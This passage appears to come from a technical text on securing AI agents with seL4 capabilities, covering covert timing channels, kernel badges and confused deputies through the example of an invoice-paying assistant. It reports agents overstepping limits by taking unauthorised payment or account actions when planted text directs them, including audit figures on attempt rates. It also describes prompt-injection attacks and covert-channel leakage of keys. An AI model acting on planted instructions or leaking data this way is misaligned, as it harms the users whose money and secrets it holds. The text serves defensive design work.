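Murray and colleagues place several conditions on how the system starts. The initial distribution of capabilities must match the policy. Only the timer may interrupt the processor, so device drivers must keep checking their devices for new data. Channels between partitions must be permanent, because seL4 deletes an object when a program deletes the last capability to it, and a program in the other partition can notice. The team met this condition by having the setup program store a copy of every cross-partition capability where no partition can reach it, so no partition can delete the last one.

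Permanent channels are awkward for agents. Programs can start and stop inside a partition, but a launcher that creates a partition for each supplier and connects it to the payment service would change the channels the theorem assumes are fixed. An operator could set up a fixed number of partitions in advance and reuse them, but someone would then have to clear everything left by one supplier before the next one's invoices arrive. The integrity theorem is more flexible, since a trusted program can change the policy between periods.

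The theorem also assumes that the hardware works as modeled, and that the compiler, the boot code and about 450 lines of assembly code are correct. The model has one processor and no direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read or write memory without going through the processor. A device with DMA could copy the mailbox into the assistant's memory without a kernel call. Murray and colleagues thought that an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, might later let them relax the assumption that there is no DMA.

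Since the papers appeared, the seL4 team has kept the proofs up to date as the kernel changed. *Above and Beyond* (Murray and Sewell, 2013) reported that system builders could use the security theorems without trusting the compiler. *safeL4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2027), a conference paper already available in 2026, lists Atmosphere, a kernel written in Rust, as having machine-checked proofs of functional correctness, memory safety and "leak freedom". Leak freedom concerns memory that a program fails to release, not leaked secrets. None of these properties implies an information-flow theorem like seL4's.

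Xu and colleagues are trying to make capabilities faster to use. They measured 379 processor cycles for one access to a kernel object in seL4 on a Raspberry Pi, a small, low-cost computer. Their own kernel, safeL4, keeps programs apart with Rust's rules instead of separate memory spaces, and its basic operations ran about 1.9 times as fast on average. This approach enlarges the trusted computing base, because the separation now holds only if the compiler and standard libraries are correct. There is little reason to accept that trade for an AI agent, since 379 cycles take less than a millionth of a second even on the Raspberry Pi, while a language model often takes seconds to produce its next output.

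### Covert channels

The 2013 theorem covers storage channels, such as a value one program leaves in a register for the next to read, but it establishes little about timing. Heiser (2016) explains in lecture slides on operating-system security that timing is harder because access control can govern the attributes of a shared resource but not the order in which programs use it over time.

How much a timing channel matters depends on how fast it can carry data. Suppose a program in the assistant's partition keeps the processor's cache busy to signal a 1 and leaves it alone to signal a 0. Another program measures its own speed and tries to tell which signal it received. Say they manage ten signals a second and the receiver misreads one in ten at random. The receiver doesn't know which ones are wrong, so some of the signals have to go towards correcting errors. The standard formula for the most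 that such a channel can reliably carry is

```
C = r × (1 − H(p))
H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)
```

where *r* is the number of signals per second and *p* is the error rate. With *p* = 0.1, *H* is about 0.469, which leaves 0.531 bits per signal, or 5.3 bits a second. A 256-bit encryption key would take about 48 seconds. One invoice total of up to 500 euros, exact to the cent, is about 16 bits and would take three.

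Real programs will do somewhat worse, because approaching this limit requires elaborate error-correcting codes. If the sender repeats each bit three times and the receiver takes the majority value, sending the key takes 77 seconds and the received copy will probably contain about seven wrong bits. A defender should still plan for the limit, since an attacker may have a better code.

The same formula gives the effect of adding noise or slowing the signals down:

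| Signals | Error rate | Capacity | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a second | 10% | 5.3 bits a second | 48 seconds |
| 10 a second | 40% | 0.29 bits a second | 15 minutes |
| 1 a minute | 10% | 0.53 bits a minute | 8 hours |

Even if noise corrupts 40% of the signals, an assistant can still send the key in 15 minutes. Slowing the channel helps more, but an assistant that runs all day could still send it.

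Time partitioning slows leakage through timing channels by giving each partition a fixed share of processor time in a fixed order, whether or not it has work to do. The timing of a program's turns then doesn't reveal whether another partition was busy. In the 2013 version of seL4, a partition could still overrun its turn by making a kernel call just before the end. Murray and colleagues suggest refusing kernel calls near the end of a turn. To limit leakage through the cache, they suggest clearing it between turns or dividing it among the partitions. All these measures reduce performance. Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can fully eliminate timing channels on modern commodity hardware, so an operator has to decide how much leakage is tolerable for a particular system.

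Partitioning does nothing about an observer outside the machine, such as a supplier who sees when a payment arrives. Delay can help there. If the assistant can choose any moment within an hour and the supplier can measure it to a tenth of a second, there are 36,000 possible moments, so the timing of one payment can carry about 15 bits. If the payment service holds every request and sends it on the hour, the supplier learns at most one bit an hour from timing, namely whether a payment came. (The amount can carry information too, but that is a leak through an approved output, which a later section covers.)

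A language model that makes one tool call every few seconds can't produce ten signals a second by itself. But if the harness lets it write and run code, that code can, and planted text might supply it.

### The connection to the model

Many agents, unlike the assistant described so far, run only the harness on the user's machine and the model on a provider's server. To get each output, the harness has to send the model's context over the network, including the text of the invoices read so far. It sends a page of 3,000 characters, or about 24,000 bits, in a single request, while the covert channel above would need 75 minutes to carry the same page.

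If the vendor installed this connection in the constructor, the answer to the user's question would be "no". In a similar case from Miller and Shapiro's example, Max offers his calculator on his web site instead of supplying the code. Cassie then can't tell what else the calculator is connected to, and no factory can help her. Under Lampson's rule, a confined program may call only programs that are trusted or themselves confined, so the user must either trust the provider or run the model inside the confinement.

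A user who trusts the provider can have the launcher grant the connection along with the folder and the payment capability. The constructor can still return "yes", and the connection becomes a channel the user has approved. The provider's servers are then part of the trusted computing base for keeping the invoices secret. The user doesn't have to trust them as much with the money. A dishonest provider could return any tool call, but the call would still go through the assistant's table of references and the spending limit, so the provider could cause no more payments than planted text could.

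The grant should be narrower than "may connect to the provider". Suppose code that the agent runs can reach the provider's address with any access key. Text planted by an attacker could include the attacker's key and have the code upload the invoices to the attacker's account, on a server the user has approved. A small connector program can prevent this by keeping the user's key private and adding it to every request. Only the harness would hold a reference to the connector, and the code that the agent runs would get no network access. The user also needs to know what the provider does with a request. If the provider's servers can search the web for the model, a search query can send the invoices beyond the provider, and nothing on the user's machine will prevent it.

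Bringing the model inside means running it on a machine the user controls, in a partition with no network connection. The model can pass the constructor's test because it only needs to read its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The user needs a model whose weights are available and hardware that can run it. Large models usually run on graphics processors, which depend on DMA, and the 2013 theorem excludes DMA. The user can still confine such a model, perhaps with an IOMMU, but the theorem doesn't prove that the confinement holds.

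An operator with several assistants may want them to share a model. Sharing the stored weights opens no overt channel between the assistants, because none of them can write to the weights. If they also share a running model server, each can learn how busy the others are by timing its own requests.

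## How a kernel attests who sent a message

Suppose an operator runs two copies of the invoice assistant, one for office supplies and one for travel, and both send requests to the same payment service. Each has its own approved payees and budget, so the service has to identify the sender before it can check a request. It can't rely on a name in the request, because the assistant's model writes that name, and text planted in a travel invoice might get the model to write "office supplies".

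Messages pass through the kernel, so the kernel can add information to them. Sender attestation is a statement about a message's origin made by the kernel or another trusted component, not by the sender. In seL4, this statement is a number called a badge, which is fixed in the capability the sender used.

### Issuing badges

Grosvenor and Walker (2026), in *seL4 Reference Manual*, describe the procedure for version 15.0.0 of the kernel. The payment service holds a capability to some unused memory and asks the kernel to turn part of it into an endpoint. It gets back a capability with every right over the endpoint and a badge of zero, which counts as no badge. The service keeps this original. For each client it then mints a capability, which means that it has the kernel make a new one for the same endpoint, with a badge the service chooses and fewer rights if it wants. Minting copies the capability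 and not the endpoint, as the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Libraries* tutorial points out, so every client's messages arrive in one place and the service needs only one loop:

```
endpoint = create endpoint                     (all rights, no badge)
office   = mint(endpoint, may send and call, badge 7)
travel   = mint(endpoint, may send and call, badge 9)
give a copy of "office" to the office assistant
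give a copy of "travel" to the travel assistant

repeat:
    request, badge = receive(endpoint)
    account = accounts[badge]
    check the request against the account, then reply
```

The assistants never handle the capabilities themselves. seL4 keeps capabilities in kernel memory, in tables of numbered slots, and a program can refer only to slots in its own table. When the travel assistant asks to send a message through slot 12, the kernel finds the capability in that slot, checks that it permits sending, copies the message to the service and puts the badge in a register where the service can read it. Unlike an access token, the number 12 is useless to another program, because there it refers to a slot in that program's own table.

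Attestation adds little time to the access check, because the badge is part of the capability that the kernel has just read. Xu and colleagues measured 379 cycles for an access in seL4, of which finding the capability took 58 and decoding and checking it took 66.

A client can't alter its badge. If it has access to its own capability table, it can copy its capability, but the copy has the same badge, and the kernel sets a new badge only when copying an unbadged capability. A client can't read its badge either, because the kernel gives the badge only to the receiver of a message sent with that capability.

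A careless programmer can still leave a service unable to identify senders correctly. On 32-bit machines, the kernel uses only the low 28 bits of a badge and silently ignores the rest, so if a service gave a client badge 268,435,463, the client's messages would arrive with badge 7. The programmer can also omit the receive call's argument that returns the badge, which leaves the service with no badge to check.

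Notifications are signals without any text, and the kernel combines their badges with a bitwise OR until the service collects them. If clients 7 and 9 both signal before then, the service gets 15 (binary 0111 OR 1001 is 1111). A service can also arrange to receive signals while it waits for ordinary messages. Signals with badges 1, 2 and 4 could then combine to 7 and look like a message from the office assistant. Grosvenor and Walker advise reserving a separate range of badges for signals.

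### The reply path

The capabilities in the example only let the assistants send to the service, so the service needs another way to reply. seL4's Call operation sends a message and makes the caller wait for the reply. The kernel gives the receiving thread (one running sequence of instructions) a reply capability that refers directly to the waiting caller and can be used only once.

The service answers each request through a reply capability rather than the badge, so two requests with badge 7 can't get each other's replies. If a payment has to wait for a bank, the service can store that request's reply capability and handle other requests in the meantime. The kernel destroys a reply capability if its caller disappears. But the capability still works if the service destroys the endpoint, so a client whose access has ended can still get the answer to an earlier request.

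The assistant doesn't have to check a badge on the answer, because the kernel guarantees that the answer comes from the thread that received the call. But to know whether that thread belongs to the real payment service, the assistant depends on whoever gave it the capability.

seL4 has four rights for endpoint capabilities:

| Right | What it allows on an endpoint |
|---|---|
| Read | receiving messages |
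| Write | sending messages |
| Grant | sending any capability along with a message |
| GrantReply | making calls, which give the receiver a reply capability and nothing more |

The assistants need Write and GrantReply. If the launcher doesn't grant GrantReply, a call still delivers the request, but the kernel then suspends the caller. The payment would go through, and the assistant would stop without getting the answer.

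### Two assistants, badges 7 and 9

Assistant 7 handles office supplies and assistant 9 handles travel, each numbered by its badge. The stationer is an approved payee for assistant 7 only.

| Step | What happens | Badge the service receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant 7 requests 120 euros for the stationer | 7 |
| 2 | Assistant 9 writes "I am 7" in its message and requests 300 euros for the stationer | 9 |
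| 3 | Assistant 7 sends assistant 9 a copy of its payment capability over some other endpoint | no message arrives |
| 4 | Assistant 9 requests 300 euros for the stationer, using the copy | 7 |

In step 2, the words "I am 7" are part of the data, just like the amount. The service looks up account 9, doesn't find the stationer among its payees, and refuses. In step 4, it looks up account 7 and pays. Nothing in the delivery distinguishes step 4 from step 1, and the kernel made no mistake in either step.

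What the kernel attests is that the sender used a capability to this endpoint with badge 7. The service's own records add that it issued badge 7 to the office assistant. It doesn't follow that the office assistant sent the message. The badge also can't show which model produced the request, since the harness could switch to another model between two requests and go on using the same capability. And it can't show why anyone made the request. If planted text gets assistant 7 to ask for 490 euros, the request arrives with a correct 7. (The next section explains why a correct identity doesn't settle whether a request is authorised.)

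Step 4 isn't always an attack. Assistant 7 might start a sub-agent for one supplier and deliberately give it a copy of the payment capability. The sub-agent's requests then count against account 7, as they should. A badge is more like an account number than a name in this respect. If the operator wants to tell the two agents' requests apart, the service has to mint another capability, say with badge 71, and record that it belongs to the same account.

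### Which rights permit the handover

To pass the payment capability to assistant 9 in step 3, assistant 7 needs a capability with Write and Grant rights to an endpoint from which assistant 9 can receive. Assistant 9 must also have named an empty slot for the incoming capability. Without Grant, the kernel delivers the text of the message but not the capability. The rights in the payment capability itself don't affect this step, and seL4 has no way to mark a capability as non-transferable. Grant on the payment endpoint wouldn't make step 3 possible, because messages sent there go to the payment service.

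The capability could also travel in a reply. When assistant 9 calls assistant 7, the reply can include a capability if the capability that assistant 7 used to *receive* the call has the Grant right. An operator who checks only send rights will miss this. A program that holds a capability to another program's slot table, as the launcher often does, can also copy the table's contents without sending a message.

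To rule out step 3, the operator therefore has to check who can reach the assistants' tables, whether there is a connection between the assistants in either direction, and whether any third program could pass a capability along.

SaltyOS, another capability kernel, has a stricter rule. Its mint operation requires the Grant right on the source capability and never includes that right in the badged capability it produces. The documentation calls this badged capability "a delegation dead-end" because the holder can send with it but can't derive another from it. This makes the client numbers a service sees more reliable, but assistant 7 can no longer give a sub-agent a capability to the service without help.

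Neither rule prevents assistant 7 from relaying. If it accepts text from assistant 9, assistant 9 can ask it to pay the stationer, and assistant 7 can send that request itself, with badge 7. The operator is still somewhat better off than if assistant 7 had handed over a copy of its capability. Assistant 7 has to take part in every relayed request, so its harness can log or refuse them. Relaying also stops when assistant 7 exits, whereas a copied capability keeps working until someone revokes it.

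The kernel records which capability each copy came from, so a service that plans ahead can revoke all the copies at once. If the service keeps its own capability with badge 7 and hands out only copies of it, revoking them deletes every copy, including the one assistant 9 obtained, without affecting badge 9. If it kept only the unbadged original, revoking everything derived from it would cut off every client.

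### When a client hands a capability back

A badge can also identify an object, such as a payment. Suppose a payment has to wait for the operator's approval. The service mints a capability with badge 1042 for that payment and gives it to assistant 7, which can return it later to cancel the payment. If the service instead accepted a text message saying "cancel 1042", any client could try to cancel another payment by changing the number.

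To cancel, assistant 7 attaches the capability to a message. Because the capability refers to the same endpoint the message is going through, the kernel "unwraps" it instead of transferring it. The kernel writes the capability's badge, 1042, into a list for the receiver and sets a bit to show that it has done so. The service now has two attested numbers, 7 from the capability used to send the message and 1042 from the one attached to it.

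On the seL4 mailing list, Indan (2022) gives delegation as the main reason to want both numbers. A passes a capability to B, B passes it to C, and C needs A's badge, not B's. Another reason is that one request may concern several things. In CellulOS, a system built on seL4, a request to configure a thread has to identify an address space, a protection domain and a piece of memory. The caller sends back a capability for each. seL4 can unwrap at most three capabilities in one message, according to CellulOS's *Endpoint Component* page. Without unwrapping, the request would take several messages, because a receiver can name only one slot for incoming capabilities.

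The service must check the bit before trusting the number. If assistant 7 attaches a capability for a different endpoint, the kernel doesn't unwrap it, even if its badge matches and the service owns both endpoints.

A returned badge, like the sender's badge, proves only that the sender had the capability. If only account 7 may cancel payment 1042, the service must compare the two numbers. If assistant 7 may delegate cancelling to a sub-agent with its own account, the service can accept the returned capability from anyone.

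Attaching capabilities to a message requires Grant on the payment endpoint, whereas ordinary requests need only GrantReply. Grant also makes the assistant and the payment service a single component in seL4's integrity proof, so the proof no longer guarantees protection between them, and the operator has to rely on the service's own code for it.

### Identities that other kernels supply

KeyKOS had a smaller version of the badge. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, dates the system's production use from 1983. KeyKOS called capabilities keys. Whoever made a key for calling a program chose a one-byte value to put in it, and the kernel delivered that byte with each call. One byte allows 256 values, enough to distinguish a few clients or levels of service.

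Most other systems attach facts about the sending process to a message, which changes the outcome of step 4. The comparison below assumes that each assistant runs as a separate process and that assistant 7 gives assistant 9 its means of reaching the service, whether that is a capability, a key, an open connection or a port.

| System | What the kernel supplies | When it captures this | What the service receives in step 4 |
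|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | badge of the capability used | each send | 7 |
| KeyKOS | byte in the key used | each call | 7's byte |
| Linux socket, peer credentials | process, user and group numbers | when the client connects | 7's numbers |
| Linux socket, message credentials | process, user and group numbers | each send | 9's numbers |
| Android Binder | user number, and usually process number | each call | 9's numbers |
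| Mach, on Apple systems | audit token of eight numbers, including user, process and process version | each send | 9's token |

On Linux, if both assistants run under the operator's account, the user ID can't distinguish them from each other or from the operator's own programs. The process ID can, but Linux may reuse it after the process exits. Suppose assistant 7 connects as process 4312, then hands the connection to another process and exits. If Linux gives 4312 to a new process, a service that looks up that ID to identify the program it is dealing with may find one that has never contacted it.

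A process can also keep its number and change its program. An attacker could send a request and then immediately load a program that the service trusts in the same process. If the service looks up the process afterwards, it finds the trusted program. Since version 6.5, Linux can give a service a handle to the process at the other end of a connection, and the handle never refers to a new process that reuses the old number. The handle doesn't solve the problem of the changed program, because the process is still the same.

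Message credentials are more current than peer credentials, but a sufficiently privileged sender can fill them with another process's IDs. The kernel requires only ordinary senders to use their own. An agent running as root could therefore use the credentials to impersonate another sender, which assistant 9 failed to do in step 2.

In Binder, Android's message system between apps and services, user numbers are a good way to identify the sender because Android normally gives every app its own. Process numbers are a poor basis for a decision here too, since Android reuses them and a one-way call supplies zero instead. The usual mistake is reading the user number too late. A service gets the caller's user number from a function that reports on the call its current thread is handling. If the service queues the request and a different thread calls the function later, the function returns the service's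 own user number, which often has far more authority than the app's. The service therefore has to read the number at once and store it with the request.

Mach's audit token includes a process version that changes when a new process reuses an old process number or when a process loads a new program. A service can detect either change by comparing the whole token, but not by comparing only the process number. Apple's XPC library, which many services use on top of Mach, introduces another timing problem. It can report a connection's token, which is the token of the latest message on that connection. If another message has arrived since the request, the service may check the wrong sender.

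A service that reuses badges can mistake one client for another. Suppose it revokes badge 7 and later gives badge 7 to a new client. A message from the old client may still be waiting at the endpoint, and the service would attribute it to the new client. seL4 has an operation that cancels all waiting messages with a given badge, but on a 64-bit machine it is simpler never to reuse a badge, since there are enough of them. The launcher can cause a similar mix-up by starting a new assistant with an old assistant's slot table, so it should empty the table first.

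For the payment service, the badge is the better starting point because the service must determine which account to charge. An audit token would be more useful to an investigator who wants to know which program sent a strange request. Android and Apple systems can provide both kinds of information. Binder and Mach also identify which of the service's objects or ports received a message, so a service that creates a separate object or port for each client gets the equivalent of a badge in addition to the process's identity.

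capOS (2026), a research operating system, treats identity as information that confers nothing. Its manual distinguishes users, principals and accounts, but none of these becomes a subject in the kernel's access decisions, and a process can invoke only the objects in its own capability table. The system currently boots in QEMU, a machine emulator, and its developers state that it is not a production system.

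### What breaks the guarantee

A badge separates two tasks only if the tasks can't use each other's capabilities. In seL4, several threads can share one slot table and one memory space, and the introductory exercises in *seL4 Libraries* start new threads this way. Suppose a single harness serves both the office and the travel accounts, with one thread for each and both payment capabilities in a shared table. Code running in the travel thread can name the office thread's slot and send a message, which the kernel will correctly stamp with badge 7. Issuing more badges won't help, so the operator has to run the tasks with separate tables and memory.

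A proxy hides its clients in much the same way. An operator may put a trusted program, called a gateway, between the assistants and the payment service to check each request before passing it on. If the gateway has one capability with badge 20, the service receives badge 20 with every request the gateway forwards. The gateway could hold a separate capability for each client and use the matching one, but then the service depends on the gateway to choose correctly.

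Returned capabilities partly solve this problem. Assistant 7 can send the gateway a copy of its payment capability, which the gateway attaches to the request it forwards. The service receives 20 as the sender and 7 as the returned badge, so a gateway that never got assistant 7's capability can't claim to act for it. But a gateway that has a copy can attach it to any request, so the two badges don't show that assistant 7 asked for this particular payment.

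A leak of the original, unbadged capability is worse. A small mistake in the launcher, such as copying the wrong slot, can cause one. Anyone who holds the original and can mint into their own slot table can create a capability with any badge. The original usually has the Read right too, so its holder can receive messages meant for the service. An assistant that called the service would then give its request and a reply capability to an impostor. The service can limit the damage by refusing every message with badge zero. This stops a client that sends through the original directly, but not one that has minted itself a badge.

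All of this assumes a correct kernel. Code that runs with the kernel's privileges can put any number in the badge register. The seL4 Foundation's July 2026 release notes, *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release*, describe a flaw that would have allowed this on some 64-bit Intel-compatible machines. A program managing a virtual machine could work with a guest inside it to make the kernel jump to an address they chose and run their code in kernel mode. Versions 13 to 15 had the flaw, in configurations that seL4's proofs don't cover.

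The same release fixed two flaws that did affect verified configurations on Arm processors. One let a program with enough authority over memory crash the system. The other could let one thread overwrite a register value that another was about to read. Neither amounts to forging a badge, and neither contradicts the proofs, which had assumed that the affected code worked. The developers then audited such code in the verified configurations for version 17.0.0. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* page credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting a number of the problems fixed in that version.

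## Why a verified caller is not the same as an authorised request

A badge identifies the capability through which a message reached the payment service, but it doesn't establish whether the service should do what the message asks. Programmers confused these two questions long before AI agents existed. The standard example is a story that Hardy (1988) calls "nearly true" in *The Confused Deputy*.

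### The compiler and the billing file

Around 1977, Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. A user ran it by typing `RUN (SYSX)FORT` and could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also changed the compiler to count how often people used language features and write the counts to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

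The company's billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open for writing. The system opened the file because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse any file outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to write elsewhere. It could refuse files in SYSX, but somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL by name, but then somebody would have to change the compiler for each new sensitive file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its author wrote it, and became wrong later, when the staff granted the license so that the compiler could write its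 statistics.

Tymshare eventually added a system call that let the compiler choose whose authority to use, its own or the user's, each time it opened a file. Under the user's authority, the request to open (SYSX)BILL would have failed. But some programs needed more than two sources of authority, and files weren't the only things that needed protection. By then, the rules for opening a file had grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors".

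### Where the inference fails

The operating system in effect reasoned like this:

1. This request comes from the compiler.
2. The compiler may write to files in SYSX.
3. Therefore this request to write to a file in SYSX is authorised.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The compiler was given its right so that it could record statistics, and the person who chose the file had no such right. Better identification would have changed nothing, because the system had already identified the compiler correctly.

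The payment service can make the same mistake with a badge. A request arrives with badge 7, which identifies the office assistant. The assistant may request payments, so the service pays. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, call authentication necessary but insufficient because it establishes which agent sent a request, but not whether the agent may take that action for a particular person and task. A commentary in SC Media gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an agent to summarize a PDF containing hidden instructions. Using valid credentials, the agent changes a customer's email address to the attacker's and triggers a password reset, though the user asked for neither.

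*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) formally defines a confused deputy by four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence. Hardy's compiler meets all four, but so does the payment service whenever it pays a legitimate bill for the assistant, which can't transfer money itself. The difference is that the operator deliberately gave the assistant authority to cause certain payments through the service, whereas nobody meant compiler users to have any authority over the billing file. A deputy is confused when it uses its own authority for a purpose chosen by someone who lacks the authority to cause that result.

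### Passing the right along with the name

Hardy's remedy is to stop giving the compiler names. Tymshare would supply a capability to the statistics file when it installed the compiler, and the user would supply one to the output file with each request:

```
function compile(source, output):
    write the debugging text to output        (capability from the user)
    write the feature counts to statistics    (capability from Tymshare)
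```

A user who holds no capability to (SYSX)BILL can no longer pass that file as `output`. A user who does have access to a file in SYSX can still send output there, without any special rule. The compiler no longer needs a right to the whole directory, and it doesn't have to interpret file names.

Miller and colleagues argue that when designation and authority can't be separated, an attacker can't trick a deputy by naming something the attacker has no access to. But they add that the deputy must keep track of what each capability is for. If the compiler failed to write through `output` and then tried every other capability it held until one worked, it could still damage the wrong file.

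The same remedy works for some agents. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee who is not allowed to read the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent can read the database because it also does administrative work. If the agent could query the database only with a capability supplied by the employee, the query would fail regardless of the model's output, because the employee has no such capability.

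### Two uses of a badge

Whether a badge gives similar protection depends on what the service does with it. It can treat the badge as an entry in a list of allowed callers:

```
request, badge = receive(endpoint)
if badge not in {7, 9}: refuse
pay from request.account to request.payee
```

Or, like the payment service's loop in the previous section, it can use the badge to look up an object that holds one client's payees, limits and remaining budget.

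If the service checks badges against a list, the travel assistant can write "office" in the account field and pay the stationer out of the office budget, because its badge is genuine and on the list. The service has the same problem as Hardy's compiler, since it has rights over both accounts and the client's text selects one. In the capability version, the message has no account field. The travel assistant's capability leads only to the travel account, so it both designates the account and permits its use, as the output capability does for the compiler.

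Genode, a framework for building operating systems out of separate components, uses the same pattern for calls between components. According to Genode's *Capability-based security*, the kernel translates the client's number for a capability into the server's own number, which the server uses to look up the matching object. Agrawal (2022), in *Design Question about implementing RPC on top of IPC*, describes a server on seL4 whose badges are the memory addresses of the objects' records. A server can safely treat a badge as an address only because clients can't alter it.

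In both versions, the payee and the amount are still text from the client, and the client's object can reject only requests outside its limits.

### An agent that holds several capabilities

Planted text is harder to deal with than the curious employee, because the supplier who wrote it doesn't ask for access to anything. The assistant already holds the payment capability, needs it for its work, and decides how to use it after reading the supplier's text. So it can be a confused deputy even when every reference is unforgeable and every badge is correct. *Security Like It's 1977*, an introduction to capabilities for agents from the security company Semgrep, lists "No confused deputies" among the properties of capabilities, which is too strong.

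In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved, for a small programming language, that capabilities don't prevent every confused deputy attack. Under their definition, a program is free of such attacks if, for every location the attacker wants to change, the attacker either can't influence its final value or could have written that value there directly. Capabilities prevent attacks like the one on the compiler, in which the attacker supplies the reference, but not attacks in which the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it. In one of the paper's examples, a privileged program copies a value from a location the attacker can write to into one the attacker can't. In another, the program writes 41 or 42 to the protected location depending on a yes-or-no value that the attacker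 sets. The attacker's value is never copied there, but it determines which number is written, much as an invoice marked "urgent" might determine which of two suppliers an assistant pays first.

Rajani and colleagues also proved that capabilities prevent every such attack under two restrictions. Privileged code must not contain a reference to anything the attacker wants to change but can't change directly, and it must not be able to read such a reference from storage. The invoice assistant would therefore have no payment capability. They concede that the restrictions make their language useless for almost all practical purposes.

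Another difficulty is that the user wants the invoice to influence the payment, since it states how much to pay. The same problem arises with the compiler's bill in the paper, because a user who submits a longer program should pay more. The paper's solution is to let the programmer "endorse" code that accepts outside influence on purpose, which excludes that code from the test. An operator could endorse the assistant's payment step in the same way, but the theorem would then give no assurance about the step that matters most.

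In *Confused deputy*, Karp (July 2026) asked other capability researchers whether anyone had proved that a capability system can't contain this vulnerability. William Leslie replied that a deputy can put its capabilities in a map and let the client choose one. A harness's table of tool names is such a map, and planted text can affect which tool is chosen. Mark Miller, who co-wrote the "myths" paper, answered that the paper's argument covers only deputies that designate things solely by capability, and that many normal deputies don't do this. He expects most of those to be safe anyway.

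We can reasonably expect ordinary code to use each capability for its intended purpose, because its author decides in advance which one to use. That expectation is much less reasonable for a language model, which decides each time from whatever is in its context. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could use the model's tools directly, and to limit the harm with safeguards that don't involve a model.

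### Splitting the agent and narrowing its handles

One such safeguard is to run a separate agent for each client. This keeps the travel assistant away from the office budget, but the office assistant still reads invoices from every office supplier. The operator therefore has to separate the sources too. David C quotes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes information from that party. Taken literally, this would stop the assistant from paying anyone, because no supplier has the right to take money from the user's account. A looser version runs a separate assistant for each supplier, with its own budget and a capability to pay only that supplier. Text in the stationer's invoice can then cause a wrong payment to the stationer, but not to anyone else.

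The launcher must decide which assistant receives an invoice without relying on the name printed on it. Some tasks also require comparing information across suppliers, such as noticing that two of them have billed for the same delivery. If another model does this by reading the assistants' summaries, planted text can reach it through them. That model should not hold all the payment capabilities, because that would recreate the original problem.

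The operator can also narrow what each capability permits. Suppose an ordinary program matches the stationer's invoice to a purchase order for 49 euros and creates a capability that pays the stationer 49 euros once. The model can choose whether to use it, but it can't pay 490. This works well when there is a reliable record of the right amount. An electricity bill usually has no purchase order, so the operator has to allow a range of amounts, and any payment within that range will go through.

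*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that pass work to other agents. A trusted component turns the user's authorisation into a grant that specifies purpose, data labels, operations, destinations and how many times agents may delegate it. Each agent can only narrow the grant it passes on. The paper reports that this design contains several attacks, including leaks to outside destinations and attempts to reuse revoked grants. It also proves that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent leaks to an authorised destination that outsiders can see. The reference line on a payment to an approved supplier is one such destination.

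### Three frameworks and their defaults

Instead of creating a capability for each payment, an operator can keep a general tool and check the arguments of every call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined whether common agent software does this by default. The title's "capability gates" are lists of the tools an agent may call, not unforgeable references. The audit, published in June, covered specific versions of the public source code of three general agent frameworks (LangChain, its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex) and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

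LangChain's default code looks up the tool named in the model's output and runs it with the arguments the model supplied. In common cases it first checks the form of the arguments, for instance that an account is text, but not whether the agent may use that account. Developers can attach callbacks, but these observe the call and don't reliably stop it. There is no human approval step by default, though developers can add one. LlamaIndex likewise checks that the named tool exists and then calls it. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions, and the access key has its own restrictions, but within those limits the toolkit forwards the amount, the customer and other values as the model wrote them. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote server, which may perform further checks.

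To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built LangChain tools for a simulated merchant and used a fixed output instead of a live model. The output was a call to change the merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain ran the call, and the merchant recorded the new account. A companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result. No real money or outside service was involved.

A fixed output does not show how often a real model would make such a call. Mellafe Zuvic reports a separate test of 27 models, in which planted text presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 19%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o mini. These figures count attempts in a sandbox, so they do not measure how often attacks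 would succeed against a system that checks the calls.

### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that sits between the model and the tools and contains no language model. It applies five stages, shown here with the invoice assistant:

| Stage | A call passes if | Example of a refused call |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | the operator's policy lists the tool | reading the mailbox |
| Authorisation | every restricted argument has an allowed value | paying an unknown account |
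| Money ceiling | the amount is a finite number from zero to the limit | paying 4,900 euros |
| Idempotency | trusted software supplied a key for recognising repeats, where the policy requires one | paying without a key |
| Default deny | it passed every other stage without an error | any call that makes a check fail |

The attacker's account wasn't on the allowed list, so ScopeGate blocked the call that LangChain had run. In a capability system, the spending-limit wrapper does much the same job.

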